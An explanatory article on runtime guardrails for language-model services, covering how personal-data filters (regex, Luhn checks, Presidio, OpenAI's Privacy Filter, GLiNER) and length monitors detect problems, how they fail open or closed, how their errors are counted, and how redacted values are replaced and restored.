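# Guardrails around language-model requests and responses: redacting personal data, detecting unusual output length, and what both miss

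## What a runtime guardrail sees and does

A runtime guardrail is a program outside a language model that checks requests or responses while the system is in use and acts on what it finds. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give different answers to the same question, so an organisation that offers one to customers cannot approve every answer in advance. Guardrails automate part of that checking. One common kind searches for personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and removes it. (Engineers usually say PII, "personally identifiable information", for the kinds on a fixed list, such as phone numbers.) Another kind measures the length of each response and raises an alarm when the length is unusual.

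People use the word "guardrail" loosely. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, apply it to lists of banned phrases, classifiers that recognise harmful content, models that judge another model's output, and monitors that can stop a running program. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, defines a runtime guardrail as a control that allows, denies, delays, escalates or reshapes an action during execution. This definition excludes written policies and audits done afterwards.

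### Guardrails and training

Developers can also try to make the model itself behave well through training, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. A guardrail does not change the weights. Many projects use both. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes how a Polish consortium trained its models on a preference dataset of 100,000 items, then added a separate module of rules and classifiers to filter and correct the models' output.

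Models still make mistakes after safety training, which is why *AgentTrust* (2026) argues for an external check on AI agents. Filters are also convenient. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski point out in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that a team can update its filters without retraining anything and reuse one set across many applications. The three work for an AI-governance vendor, and they worry that this convenience leads companies to treat guardrails as the main defence when they should be the backup.

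Developers can also write better standing instructions for the model (the "system prompt"), which takes less work than either. But *Output guardrails* (2024) reports that the team behind GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot, added a check on the answers because deliberate attempts to make the assistant misbehave had exposed problems the team did not believe new wording would fix. *GuardianAgentBench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared guardrails with system prompts on agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. Across six models, three simple rule-based guardrails scored between 2.8 and 7.7 points higher than a safety-minded system prompt.

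### One request through a support assistant

Suppose an online shop runs a typical customer-support assistant that sends 100,000 responses a day. Engineers measure the length of a response in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are often words or parts of words. The assistant's median response is 200 tokens long, or a couple of paragraphs, not counting the hidden reasoning that some models write before the visible answer. The model picks one token after another until it picks an end-of-sequence token or reaches the maximum length the operator has set.

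A runtime guardrail can check text at four points. Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her kettle has not arrived, and includes her order number, her email address and the number of the card she paid with. The first check can run on this user input. The shop's software then searches its help pages and old case notes for relevant passages, and a second check can inspect these retrieved documents before the model receives them with the question. The model next requests a look-up in the order database, which returns the customer's name, her home address and the courier's last scan. A third check can inspect that tool result before the model gets it. The model then writes its response, and a fourth check can hold it until it passes. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, part of the documentation for the company's own guardrail library, covers the same points and describes checks on input and output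 as the most common.

Where a check runs limits what it can catch. A filter on the customer's message can remove the card number before the model receives it, but not the home address, which came from the database. A filter on the response can catch an address that belongs to another customer, but by then the model, which often runs on another company's servers, has received everything. TrueFoundry, a vendor, says in its documentation that input validation often runs alongside the model request to save time. A check that runs this way can still stop the answer, but it can't keep the card number from the model, so redaction has to finish before the request is sent. If customers can upload files by a route with no check on it, the filter on chat messages won't check those files.

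*GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record that the UK's technology department (DSIT) published in October 2025, describes a chat service that checks every incoming question for common patterns such as phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers. If it finds a match, the system rejects the question and tells the user. It stores only the questions that pass the check, and keeps them for 12 months.

In preparation, before anyone asked a question, the team used the documents' metadata to drop whole types of page that were likely to contain personal data or were unsuitable for a chatbot. This cut more than 700,000 pages to a searchable index of about 100,000. When the chatbot is running, a model reads each answer, and the system withholds the answer if it fails the check. DSIT expects that this check will "very likely" catch any personal data the pattern check missed, but the record gives no figure.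 *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the developers' documentation, describes the output check as another call to the language model, which returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke.

An output check like this adds delay and expense to every answer. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) notes that output guardrails have to wait for the model and process more text than input guardrails do. They are worth this when a request that looks harmless leads to a harmful answer.

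### What happens after a finding

If a check finds nothing, the text passes. Otherwise, the shop can redact it by removing or replacing only the sensitive characters. For example, the model might receive the customer's message with a label in place of the card number. The shop can also block the text, send the problem back to the model and ask for another attempt, or let the text through and alert a member of staff.

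Some systems separate detection from action because the same finding may need different treatment in different places. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's version. Its detectors run in parallel without access to each other's results, and a separate policy manager collects all the findings and then passes, masks or blocks the text. A policy can therefore allow a person's name or a mildly rude sentence but block a sentence that combines a name with hateful language. Policies can also vary by jurisdiction without changes to the detectors.

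Blocking a message doesn't always keep it from the model, because chatbots resend the earlier conversation with each new message. If a developer's code adds the customer's message to the history before the check runs, a blocked message containing her card number stays there and goes to the model again on every later turn, even though she saw a refusal. OpenAI warns users of its guardrails library about this problem.

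Retrying works best when the guardrail can identify the specific fault. Naik and colleagues intercepted each tool call that an agent proposed and checked it against three simple rules, covering missing arguments, skipped steps and redundant calls. The guardrail returned a faulty call with a note describing the problem, such as a missing user ID, and the agent revised its plan and tried again. After a set number of failures, the guardrail blocked the call permanently and sent a person the full history. This recovered a respectable 19.9% of the agents' failures, though about four in five remained, and wrongly interfered with only 0.5% of correct behaviour.

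A guardrail that flags content for human review needs enough reviewers to handle its alerts. IBM and Red Hat ran OneShield as a bot on InstructLab, an open-source project in which volunteers submit training material for language models. The bot marked suspect submissions and blocked the automatic merge until someone from a triage team of about ten had looked at them. DeLuca and colleagues report that the team confirmed violations in 8.25% of more than 1,200 submissions, or roughly a hundred. Ten people can handle that many, but not the 8,250 responses a day that the same share of the shop's traffic would produce.

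### When the check itself crashes

A guardrail can time out, lose its connection or have a typo in its settings. The operator has to choose in advance whether a request then goes through unchecked (failing open) or is stopped (failing closed). If the shop's traffic were even through the day, an hour's outage would leave either about 4,200 responses unchecked or about 4,200 customers without an answer.

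Guardrail libraries differ in what they do by default when a guardrail cannot run, and in what they call that behavior. OpenAI's library defaults to "fail-safe" mode, which, despite its name, fails open and lets the request continue. Developers who want requests to stop must turn on the strict "fail-secure" mode. Under the default, a guardrail that cannot run, for instance because someone entered an invalid model name, returns the same result as one that ran and found nothing, so operators can tell the two apart only by reading the error logs.

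Penserai's *LLM guardrails* documents a small open-source project with the opposite default. It blocks when a check is missing, on the assumption that an operator who switches on a safety check expects this. It also counts every error under either setting, so operators can tell from the error count when a filter has stopped working. Security guidance also tends to favour blocking. Authgear's *OWASP Top 10 2025*, a vendor's guide to a list of common security risks in web applications, places "fail-open" behaviour in a category that was new to the list in 2025.

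Still, failing closed is the wrong choice for some checks. Stopping responses is defensible when the shop's personal-data filter fails, because a leaked address cannot be retracted. But if the length monitor fails, and it only sends alerts, stopping 100,000 responses a day would do far more damage than missing those alerts. TrueFoundry therefore lets operators choose separately how a guardrail handles violations and errors. It recommends starting in a log-only mode to see what a guardrail would have caught before it blocks anyone.

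### Two ways to detect a problem

Personal-data filters mostly work by searching text for anything that fits a description set in advance. The description can be a pattern, such as sixteen digits in a row for a payment card, or a model trained on examples of names and addresses. In both cases, when the filter raises an alarm, it can report which description the text fitted and where.

A length monitor measures how far each new response's length is from a baseline, the record of normal traffic. Engineers call this anomaly detection. If the shop's assistant produces a response of 6,000 tokens, thirty times the median, the monitor can flag it even if nobody foresaw the cause. But the alarm gives almost no information about why the response is long. The model may have got stuck repeating itself, or the customer may have asked for the full warranty terms.

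Matching misses anything nobody described, and a length monitor misses anything of ordinary length. Some failures get past both. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return the kettle when the shop allows 14. The answer is about 190 tokens long and contains no personal data, so both guardrails pass it. Burt and colleagues write that inaccurate but plausible financial or medical guidance can likewise look completely normal to a guardrail.

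### Counting the mistakes

Guardrails err in two directions, and one number cannot describe both. Say that on a given day 500 of the shop's 100,000 responses contain personal data that should not be there, and the filter on the output produces these counts:

| | Filter flags it | Filter passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response contains personal data | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Response is harmless | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
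| Total | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the filter catches, here 450 of 500 (90%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, here 995 of 99,500 (1%). Precision is the share of alarms that are true cases, here 450 of 1,445 (about 31%). More than two in three alarms are false, despite the high recall and low false-positive rate, because harmless responses outnumber true cases by 199 to 1. Overall accuracy is misleading here because this filter gets 98.96% of responses right, while one that flagged nothing would get 99.5%.

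Precision also drops in practice when true cases are rare. DeLuca and colleagues tested a OneShield detector for text about self-harm and measured 96% precision with a false-positive rate of 2%. On the background passages in InstructLab submissions, the false-positive rate fell to 0.24% and recall was 100%, but precision dropped to 37.5%. These rates imply that about a third of the test texts were true cases, compared with fewer than two in a thousand of the submitted passages. The perfect recall on those passages is therefore probably based on a handful of cases. A precision figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common true cases were in the data behind it.

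Most detectors give a score, and the operator picks a threshold, the score or length beyond which the guardrail acts. Lowering the threshold on the shop's filter might let it catch 490 of the 500 true cases, raising recall to 98%, but also make it flag 5% of the harmless responses. It would then flag 5,465 responses in total, and precision would fall to 9%. Amer and colleagues observe that a guard can avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by passing everything. For rules that depend on a text's meaning or effect, they recommend that whoever sets the rule write down a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, instead of promising that the system will never produce output that breaks the rule.

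The false-alarm rate the shop should tolerate depends on what the guardrail does when an alarm goes off. A false alarm that masks a product name spoils one sentence, while one that blocks the response leaves a customer without an answer. If a person reads every alarm and needs a minute for each, the 1,445 alarms in the table take about 24 hours of work a day, and the alarms at the lower threshold take 91 hours.

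## How personal data is found in text

A card number and a person's name have little in common as text, so most personal-data filters combine several detectors. Suppose the shop receives this message:

> Hi, Priya Nair here. Order 2026091800473315 has not arrived. I paid with card 5555 5555 5555 4444. Please email priya.nair@example.com.

The shop wants to hide the name, card number and email address before the message goes to the model, but keep the order number because the assistant needs it to look up the parcel. Each detector marks what it finds as a span, a stretch of text with a start, an end and a label such as "email address".

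### Patterns

The simplest detector is a regular expression (regex), a formula that describes a sequence of characters. A basic one for email addresses is:

`[A-Za-z0-9._%+-]+@[A-Za-z0-9.-]+\.[A-Za-z]{2,}`

The square brackets list the allowed characters, and a plus sign after them means "one or more of these". The formula matches a run of letters, digits and a few symbols, then an @ sign, then a run of letters, digits, dots and hyphens, and then a dot followed by at least two letters.

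In Priya's message, the first run matches "priya.nair". The second run first matches as many characters as possible, "example.com.", including the full stop that ends her sentence. That leaves nothing to match the final dot and letters, so the search program gives characters back one at a time until the rest of the formula fits. The second run is then "example", the ending is ".com", and the full stop stays outside the span.

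Yashwant, Sharma and two colleagues at the staffing company ManpowerGroup use a pattern of this shape in a filter for CVs (*Redacting Personal Data*, 2026). Six other patterns find items such as phone numbers and street addresses. Some of the patterns also check the neighbouring text. One matches a date only if it follows "DOB" or "Date of birth", so the years in which somebody held a job stay readable. It replaces the date and leaves the label in place.

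Names don't follow a fixed pattern that software can match. "Priya Nair" is two capitalised words, but so are "Shift Supervisor" and "Northwind Logistics". As Yashwant and colleagues point out, a pattern for any two capitalised words would also hide job titles, companies and places. It would miss names typed in lower case. Early software for redacting medical records added lists of known names to its patterns, but names vary too much for a list to hold them all.

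### The Luhn test

Card numbers have 12 to 19 digits. A pattern that matches any run of that length finds them easily, but it also matches many other numbers, including some order numbers. Drupal's *checksum-validated PII guardrail plugins (Luhn for credit cards, MOD-97 for IBANs)*, a proposal for the web-publishing system's AI tools, gives these false matches as a reason to add a checksum test, since language models often write long numbers unrelated to cards.

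Card numbers have a built-in check for typing errors, called the Luhn test, that a filter can use to help identify them. The card issuer chooses the last digit so that the whole number passes. The test doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. The number passes if the sum of these results and the remaining digits is a multiple of ten.

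The card number in Priya's message is one that payment companies publish for testing. After the doubling step, each 5555 becomes 1, 5, 1, 5, which adds up to 12, and the 4444 becomes 8, 4, 8, 4, which adds up to 24. The total is 12 + 12 + 12 + 24 = 60, so the number passes. The same steps on the order number give 14 + 19 + 15 + 16 = 64, so it fails, and the filter leaves it unchanged.

The order number could have passed the Luhn test by chance. For any first fifteen digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits brings the total to a multiple of ten. A random 16-digit number therefore passes one time in ten, so the test removes about nine in ten false matches. If the shop numbers its orders consecutively, the order ending in 3311 passes, and a filter that relied on the Luhn test alone would hide it from the assistant.

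Nightfall's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected*, a vendor help page, gives this one-in-ten rate as the reason for further checks. Nightfall also compares a number's opening digits and exact length with those that real card networks use. This would keep the order number ending in 3311 from being mistaken for a card number, because no major network's card numbers start with 2026.

A checksum can also cause misses. Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the checksum, so if Priya mistypes one digit, the filter lets the other fifteen through to the model. Nightfall drops numbers that fail the checksum before it computes any score, so lowering the threshold does not bring them back. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the company's Purview data-protection service ignores card numbers reserved for testing. If an engineer tried Priya's message on Purview,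 it would miss the number, but that miss wouldn't show whether Purview detects real card numbers.

### Context words and confidence scores

Many kinds of number have no checksum. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists one for British NHS numbers and international bank account numbers, but not for American passport, bank account or social security numbers. To identify these, a detector also has to use the surrounding words.

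Presidio is Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding and removing personal data. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, the toolkit runs a set of recognisers, each of which searches for one or more kinds of personal data. Some use patterns, some use a trained model and some combine the two. Every finding has a type, start and end positions in the text, and a confidence score from 0 to 1.

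Whoever writes a recogniser picks the scores for its patterns, so the scores are not measured probabilities. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* lists three patterns for PAN, the Indian tax identifier. The strictest requires five letters, four digits and a letter, with only certain letters allowed in fourth place, and scores 0.5. A looser pattern allows any letter in fourth place and scores 0.1. The loosest accepts almost any ten characters that include a letter and four digits in a row, and scores 0.01.

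Presidio then raises a finding's score if a suitable word stands nearby. Microsoft's *Example 6* demonstrates this with American ZIP codes, which are hard to recognise because any five digits fit the pattern. The developer gives the pattern a score of 0.01 and lists "zip" as a context word. If Presidio finds that word near the digits, it adds 0.35 by default, and if the result is still below 0.4, it sets the score to 0.4:

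new score = max(old score + 0.35, 0.4)

In "My zip code is 90210", the sum is only 0.36, so the score becomes 0.4. If a customer wrote "PAN" beside a tax number, the scores of the three PAN patterns would rise to 0.85, 0.45 and 0.4.

Presidio compares the dictionary forms of words, so "cards" counts as "card". By default it handles only single words, so the phrase "permanent account number", which the PAN recogniser also lists, should have no effect unless a developer replaces this part of the software. Developers can also supply context words with the request, such as the label "zip" on the box where customers enter their details. The label can then raise the score even though nobody typed the word.

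After this step, Presidio removes duplicates, drops findings below a cut-off, and then drops anything on an "allow list" of text the operator wants to keep. The default cut-off is 0, so the ZIP recogniser would mark every five-digit number in a message. Yashwant and colleagues set the cut-off to 0.4. At that level, matches for all three PAN patterns pass when "PAN" appears nearby, but only matches for the strict pattern pass without it.

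Microsoft's two products treat the word "card" differently. In Presidio, it doesn't affect the score of Priya's card number, because any card number that passes the Luhn test already gets the top score of 1.0. Purview assigns high confidence to a number that passes the test if a keyword such as "card" appears within 300 characters, and low confidence otherwise. Priya's message is so short that "card" is close to both long numbers, so Purview would also have assigned high confidence to her order number if it had happened to pass the Luhn test.

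Context words can also push a harmless number over the cut-off. Presidio's recogniser for American bank accounts matches any number of 8 to 17 digits and relies on nearby words to identify real account numbers. If a customer wrote "account" next to her order number, Presidio could therefore redact it. The shop can prevent this by adding a pattern for its order numbers to the allow list. When Presidio redacts something unexpected, it can show which recogniser found it, which context word raised the score, and what the score was before and after.

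IBM's OneShield also scores the personal data it finds by context. DeLuca and colleagues describe an extractor that labels each item as one of 13 types, followed by a component that uses the surrounding text to identify highly sensitive data.

### Trained recognisers

An unknown name has no fixed format and no checksum, so finding one requires a model trained on examples. In named-entity recognition (NER), people mark the names, places and organisations in a large collection of text, and a model learns from these examples to label new text. The model uses the surrounding words as well as the name itself. "Hi" before "Priya Nair" and "here" after it both suggest a person, so the model can recognise the name even if it never appeared in the training text.

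By default, Presidio finds names with spaCy, an open-source language-processing library. In worked examples from Microsoft, every name spaCy finds gets a score of 0.85. A cut-off on this score therefore does little to separate certain names from doubtful ones, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would drop every name.

Yashwant and colleagues found that spaCy sometimes labelled ordinary words as people, including the "jack" in "pallet jack", a hand-operated truck for moving pallets. They made a list of such words and told the filter to ignore any detected name containing one. This corrected the "pallet jack" error, but a filter with "jack" on its list would presumably also fail to redact the name of someone called Jack.

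### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI (2026) released a more elaborate recogniser, Privacy Filter, in April. It marks eight kinds of item: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers (including card numbers), and secrets such as passwords. Anyone can download the model and run it on a laptop or in a web browser, so the shop could check Priya's message without sending it to another company.

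OpenAI first trained a small model, much like its gpt-oss language models, to generate text. It then replaced the last layer, which scored possible next tokens, with one that scores labels, and trained the model further on text with the personal data marked. It also let the model use the text after each token, as well as the text before it, because a filter receives the whole message at once. This helps with a message like "442 222 47571 is my home landline number", where the words that identify the number come after it.

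Clues still help more when they come before the personal data than after it. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic sentences, Privacy Filter caught 92% of phone numbers that followed a clue, 57% of those that came before one and 32% of those without any. If a customer answers "What's your number?" with digits alone, the filter has very little context for recognizing them as a phone number unless it also receives the question.

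The model has 1.5 billion weights but uses only about 50 million for each token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small sub-networks, and only four process each token. This makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary computer.

At each layer, a token can draw directly on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it, a window of 257 tokens including itself, or roughly 200 words of English. The whole text can be up to 128,000 tokens long. Priya's message fits inside one window, but a long complaint with an email thread attached is too long.

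Information can travel beyond the window by passing from layer to layer, but eight layers can carry it at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in either direction. OpenAI tested long-distance clues with conversations in which someone says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, then gives the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the distance grew. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such cases. More of them might help at moderate distances, but not beyond the 1,024-token limit, because information from the clue cannot reach the number.

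Privacy Filter processes all the tokens in a message in one forward pass, or one run through the model's layers. A chatbot listing the personal data would need a pass for each token of its answer. Privacy Filter gives each token 33 scores, one for text that is not personal data and four for each of the eight categories. The four scores in a category are for a token that begins an item, continues it, ends it or is the whole item.

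The simplest way to use these scores would be to give each token its highest-scoring label. The trouble is that the labels may not fit together. Suppose that "Priya" and "Nair" are one token each and that the model gives them these probabilities:

| | Begins a name | Ends a name | Is a whole name | Not personal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Nair | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

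Privacy Filter chooses the valid sequence of labels with the highest score, even if that means passing over the most likely label for a word. In "Priya Nair", the most likely label for "Priya" is "whole name" and the most likely for "Nair" is "ends a name", but that pair is invalid because the second name ends without having begun. The best valid pair is "begins a name, ends a name", which scores 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The next best is "whole name, not personal data", which scores 0.45 × 0.30 = 0.135. The filter therefore marks "Priya Nair" as one name.

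A message of 40 tokens has 33⁴⁰ possible sequences of labels, far too many to compare. Privacy Filter uses the Viterbi algorithm, which goes through the message token by token. For each of the 33 labels, it keeps only the best valid sequence so far that ends in that label. It can discard the others ending in that label because any continuation would multiply their scores and the best one's by the same amount. Each new token takes at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons, and the algorithm still finds the best sequence for the whole message.

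The decoder also has six settings that make it more or less likely to choose certain moves between labels, such as staying outside personal data, starting an item, continuing it, closing it, or going straight from one item to the next. Users can change these settings to trade precision for recall without retraining the model.

Suppose a customer asks "Is Rowan still on the way?", and the model gives "Rowan" a probability of 0.4 of being a person and 0.6 of not being personal data. By default, the filter leaves the name in. If the shop doubles the weight on starting an item of personal data, the comparison becomes 0.8 against 0.6, and the filter marks the name. (The real decoder uses logarithms, so it adds instead of multiplying.) This improves recall if Rowan is the courier, but if Rowan is a model of kettle, it lowers precision and the assistant loses the product name it needs to answer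 the question.

A higher weight on continuing an item has a similar effect within a span. It can keep a long address in one piece when the model has low confidence in the flat number in the middle, but it may also include a few harmless words at the end. Shifting the weights the other way gives fewer, shorter spans. OpenAI advises users to test the filter on their own kind of text before relying on it.

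**What the labels cover.** OpenAI defines a private date as one that identifies a private person, such as a date of birth. Yet in a sample email published with the release, the filter masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody, and masks a project's file number as an account number. It could easily mask Priya's order number too, even though the Luhn test did not flag it. The filter has no setting for changing what a category covers, so a shop that wanted to keep order numbers would have to train the model further or restore them with its own rule.

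### Categories chosen at run time

GLiNER is a family of detectors that receive a list of categories with each request. The operator writes the categories in ordinary words, such as "person" or "courier tracking code". The model converts each category and each candidate stretch of text into a list of numbers, then scores how well the two match. The operator can add a category by adding a line to the list, but the model may recognise it poorly if nothing similar appeared in its training.

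*GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) presents two compact versions of a model. The first processes the message and the categories together, so each can affect how the model interprets the other, but it has to process the categories again for every message. The second processes them separately and can store the results for the categories, which saves more work as the number of categories grows.

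Both took about 0.02 seconds per request on a data-centre graphics processor, and storing the categories saved only a thousandth of a second. WildGuard, a moderation model with seven billion weights that writes out its verdict, took 0.74 seconds. Another model that also writes out its verdict, with eight billion weights, took only 0.05 seconds.

Patterns are still useful alongside flexible categories. Minko and colleagues' own system uses the model mainly for names and addresses, and uses rules for phone numbers, card numbers and tax identifiers.

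The most flexible detector is a general-purpose language model with a written instruction, such as to list all personal data in a message except order numbers and product names. The operator can change the policy by rewriting a sentence, and a capable model can follow the "marigold" clue across a long conversation. Microsoft's *presidio-analyzer 2.2.362*, the March 2026 release of Presidio's detection software, supports language models as detectors alongside its other recognisers.

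This flexibility adds time and expense to every message. In the workload that Yashwant and colleagues measured, a typical call to a language model took about nine seconds, compared with 13 milliseconds for their fastest filter that could find unknown names. The call was for a different task, and generating a short list of names would take less time, but the gap is large. If the language model runs on an outside company's servers, the check also sends that company the data the shop wanted to keep in-house.

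A slow detector is easier to justify for labeling training data, which needs to be done only once. OpenAI used models from its GPT-5 family to label some of the training data for Privacy Filter. It prompted them for either a list of positions or marks inside the text, and tried each format at two levels of reasoning effort. Running all four combinations on every customer message would be excessive, but Privacy Filter, the small model trained partly on these labels, needs only one pass per message.

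### Known customers and overlapping spans

In many conversations, such as when a customer has logged in to a shop, the system already has the person's name on file and can search the text for it. Yashwant and colleagues call this the known-entity rule. Their filter searches the whole text for the person's full name and for each part of it with at least two characters, ignoring capitalization and starting with the longest. This search needs no model. For a customer named Priya Nair, it finds both "PRIYA NAIR" in a heading and "Priya" at the end of a letter.

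The rule misses misspellings and other people mentioned in the message, such as the neighbour who took in the parcel. In the CVs, it covered the applicants but not their referees, so the filter still needed named-entity recognition (NER). The rule can also redact ordinary words. For a customer named Will May, a search that ignores capitals would remove both "will" and "may" from "When will it arrive? I may be out."

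With several detectors at work, some spans overlap. To merge them, Yashwant and colleagues sort all the spans by where they start, with the longer one first if two start at the same place. The filter then goes down the list and skips any span that overlaps one it has already accepted. If the shop combined this method with the known-person rule, a trained recogniser and Presidio's patterns, Priya's message would produce a list like this:

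| Detector | Text marked | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known-person rule | Priya Nair | Person | Kept |
| Trained recogniser | Priya Nair | Person | Skipped |
| Card pattern and Luhn test | 5555 5555 5555 4444 | Card number | Kept |
| Email pattern | priya.nair@example.com | Email address | Kept |
| Known-person rule | priya | Person | Skipped |
| Known-person rule | nair | Person | Skipped |
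| Web-address pattern | example.com | Web address | Skipped |

The order in which the filter accepts spans matters for the email address, because the known-person rule also matches "priya" at the start of the address. If the filter accepted the shorter span first, it would skip the full address and mark "priya", "nair" and "example.com" as three separate items. If there were also no web-address pattern, "@example.com" would stay readable. Presidio's own clean-up removes a span inside another only if both have the same type, so it would report both the email address and the web address within it, and the next program would have to choose between them.

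Sorting spans by where they start can fail when one detector marks too much text. Yashwant and colleagues found that spaCy sometimes extended a name at the top of a CV into the address on the next line. If spaCy marks "Andre Kowalczyk" and the "4521" below it as one person, the span for "4521 Maple Ave" starts later and overlaps that one, so the filter skips the address and leaves "Maple Ave" in the text. To prevent this, the researchers cut every name at the first line break before merging the spans.

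Some detectors split one item into several. GLiNER models often mark the street, flat number and city separately, while the benchmark that Minko and colleagues used counts them as one address. All the models scored close to zero on addresses until the software joined the pieces. Joining them also hides the commas and spaces between them, which would show how many parts the address had.

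## What happens to a detected value

Once a filter has marked the personal data in a text, the shop has to decide what to put in its place. Suppose a member of staff gives the assistant this case note and asks for a reply to the person who wants the refund:

> Priya Nair bought the kettle as a gift for Daniel Reed, and Daniel Reed wants a refund.

The shop gives refunds only to buyers, so the right reply is a polite no. Whether the model can work that out depends on how the filter treats the two names:

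| Treatment | What the model receives | What it can still work out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Nothing | Nothing |
| Uniform label | [REDACTED] bought the kettle as a gift for [REDACTED], and [REDACTED] wants a refund. | Somebody wants a refund, but not whether that person is the buyer |
| Numbered placeholders | [PERSON_1] bought the kettle as a gift for [PERSON_2], and [PERSON_2] wants a refund. | The recipient wants the refund |
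| Realistic substitutes | Laura Bennett bought the kettle as a gift for Peter Walsh, and Peter Walsh wants a refund. | The recipient wants the refund |

Blocking prevents any of the data from leaving, but the staff member has to rewrite the note or answer it by hand. With the uniform label, nothing shows who wants the money, so the model may well offer Daniel a refund. A label such as [PERSON], which the PLLuM guard uses, shows what kind of item is missing but is still the same for both people.

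Yashwant and colleagues number their placeholders to distinguish people. Their filter ignores capitalization when it compares names, so "PRIYA NAIR" and "Priya Nair" share a number. But "Priya" alone gets a new number, so a note that switched to first names halfway through would seem to involve extra people.

Realistic substitutes read like ordinary text, but they can mislead the model. If "James Bennett" replaced "Priya", the reply might call her "he". *Veil-Then-Reveal* (Elmahallawy, Shaaban and Carroll, 2026) describes a system that avoids this by choosing substitutes that match the original name's gender and language region. However, the company running the model can still learn her gender and language region.

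### Can a model recover the original?

Placeholders show exactly where the personal data was, which might help someone guess it. In *SurrogateShield*, Jathanna (2026) tested this with software that runs on the user's computer and replaces personal data with substitutes before a message is sent. Jathanna prepared two versions of 100 queries containing 196 personal values, one with substitutes and one with Presidio's placeholders, then asked Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to recover the originals. In the prompt, Jathanna told the model that a privacy tool had altered the text and which kinds of data the tool had replaced.

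The model recovered three of the 196 values (1.53%) from the placeholders, one person's name and two places, and none from the substitutes. Three recoveries are too few to show that substitutes are safer. If both treatments were equally safe, all three would still come from the same treatment a quarter of the time, just as three coin tosses would all match. Zero in 196 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%. The queries were synthetic, written by another Claude model.

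Jathanna argues that a stronger model would do no better, because a random substitute has no connection to the original. This is true of random substitutes, though the rest of a message can still identify someone. Some of the software's substitutes, however, do keep a connection to the original. When a user asks for something nearby, such as a pharmacy, the software keeps the street and moves the house number up or down by 2 to 8 to keep the answer useful. Anyone who knows this rule can narrow the real house down to 14 numbers. If the message mentions a sensitive subject such as abortion or domestic violence, the software replaces the whole address instead.

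### What redaction does to the quality of the work

Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026), in *Redakto*, measured how much redaction hurts a model's performance. They trained three models on original case documents from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court had found a violation. They then tested the models on redacted documents. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

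| Treatment of names, dates, places and organisations | XLM-RoBERTa | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left in | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Label such as [PERSON] | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Random letters and digits | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| XXXX for everything | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

Redaction lowered scores by at most 0.03, and scores varied by 0.01 or 0.02 between repeated runs. This is a respectable result for documents that contained 86 private items on average. Scores were lower on documents with more private items, but the difference was about the same when nothing was redacted, probably because those documents were also longer and more complex.

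Redaction was unlikely to affect this task much, though, because whether a state violated someone's rights seldom depends on the person's name, and these models only choose a label, while the shop's assistant has to write a reply. In a second task, models identified the purpose of a doctor's remark. In one example, about a patient with facial pain, redaction changes "54-year-old female" to "[DATE] female". The purpose of the remark is still clear, but a chatbot asked what might be causing the pain would not know the patient's age.

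Jathanna compared the altered queries with the originals using BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85%, and those with placeholders scored 81.59%. Part of this large gap probably reflects how little "[PERSON]" resembles a name. The score also doesn't directly measure the quality of the answers, which Jathanna leaves to future work.

### Putting the real values back

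The shop can't send Daniel a letter that begins "Dear [PERSON_2]". Reversible replacement solves this in four steps:

1. The shop's software replaces each name and stores the pairs, here [PERSON_1] = Priya Nair and [PERSON_2] = Daniel Reed.
2. It sends only the altered note to the model.
3. The model answers, "Dear [PERSON_2], we can only refund the buyer. Please ask [PERSON_1] to contact us."
4. The software looks up each placeholder in the stored pairs and puts the name back before anyone reads the letter.

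If the software sends the restored letter back as part of the conversation history, the model receives both real names. To prevent this, SurrogateShield keeps two copies of every conversation, one with real values for the user and one with substitutes for the model.

### When the model changes a placeholder

Step 4 works only if the software can recognise the placeholders in the model's answer. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) tested this with two small models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4. Each wrote a summary and a reply letter for 190 synthetic documents in British English and 190 in Russian. In the 760 English answers, the models altered 65 placeholders. The software restored all 65 because it tolerates changes such as a missing bracket or an extra space. Only one other placeholder failed.

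Russian names were harder to restore because their endings change with their role in the sentence, so the software has to choose the right form. With the worse of the two models, it restored only 94.6% of name placeholders correctly. Its errors were often plural surnames, such as "Kharitony" for "Kharitonov".

Beskorovainyi wrote both the software and the test, and published the documents and rules before the final run. The scoring behind the English result was still somewhat lenient, because it checked only that each real value appeared somewhere in the restored text. A letter that swapped Priya and Daniel could have passed.

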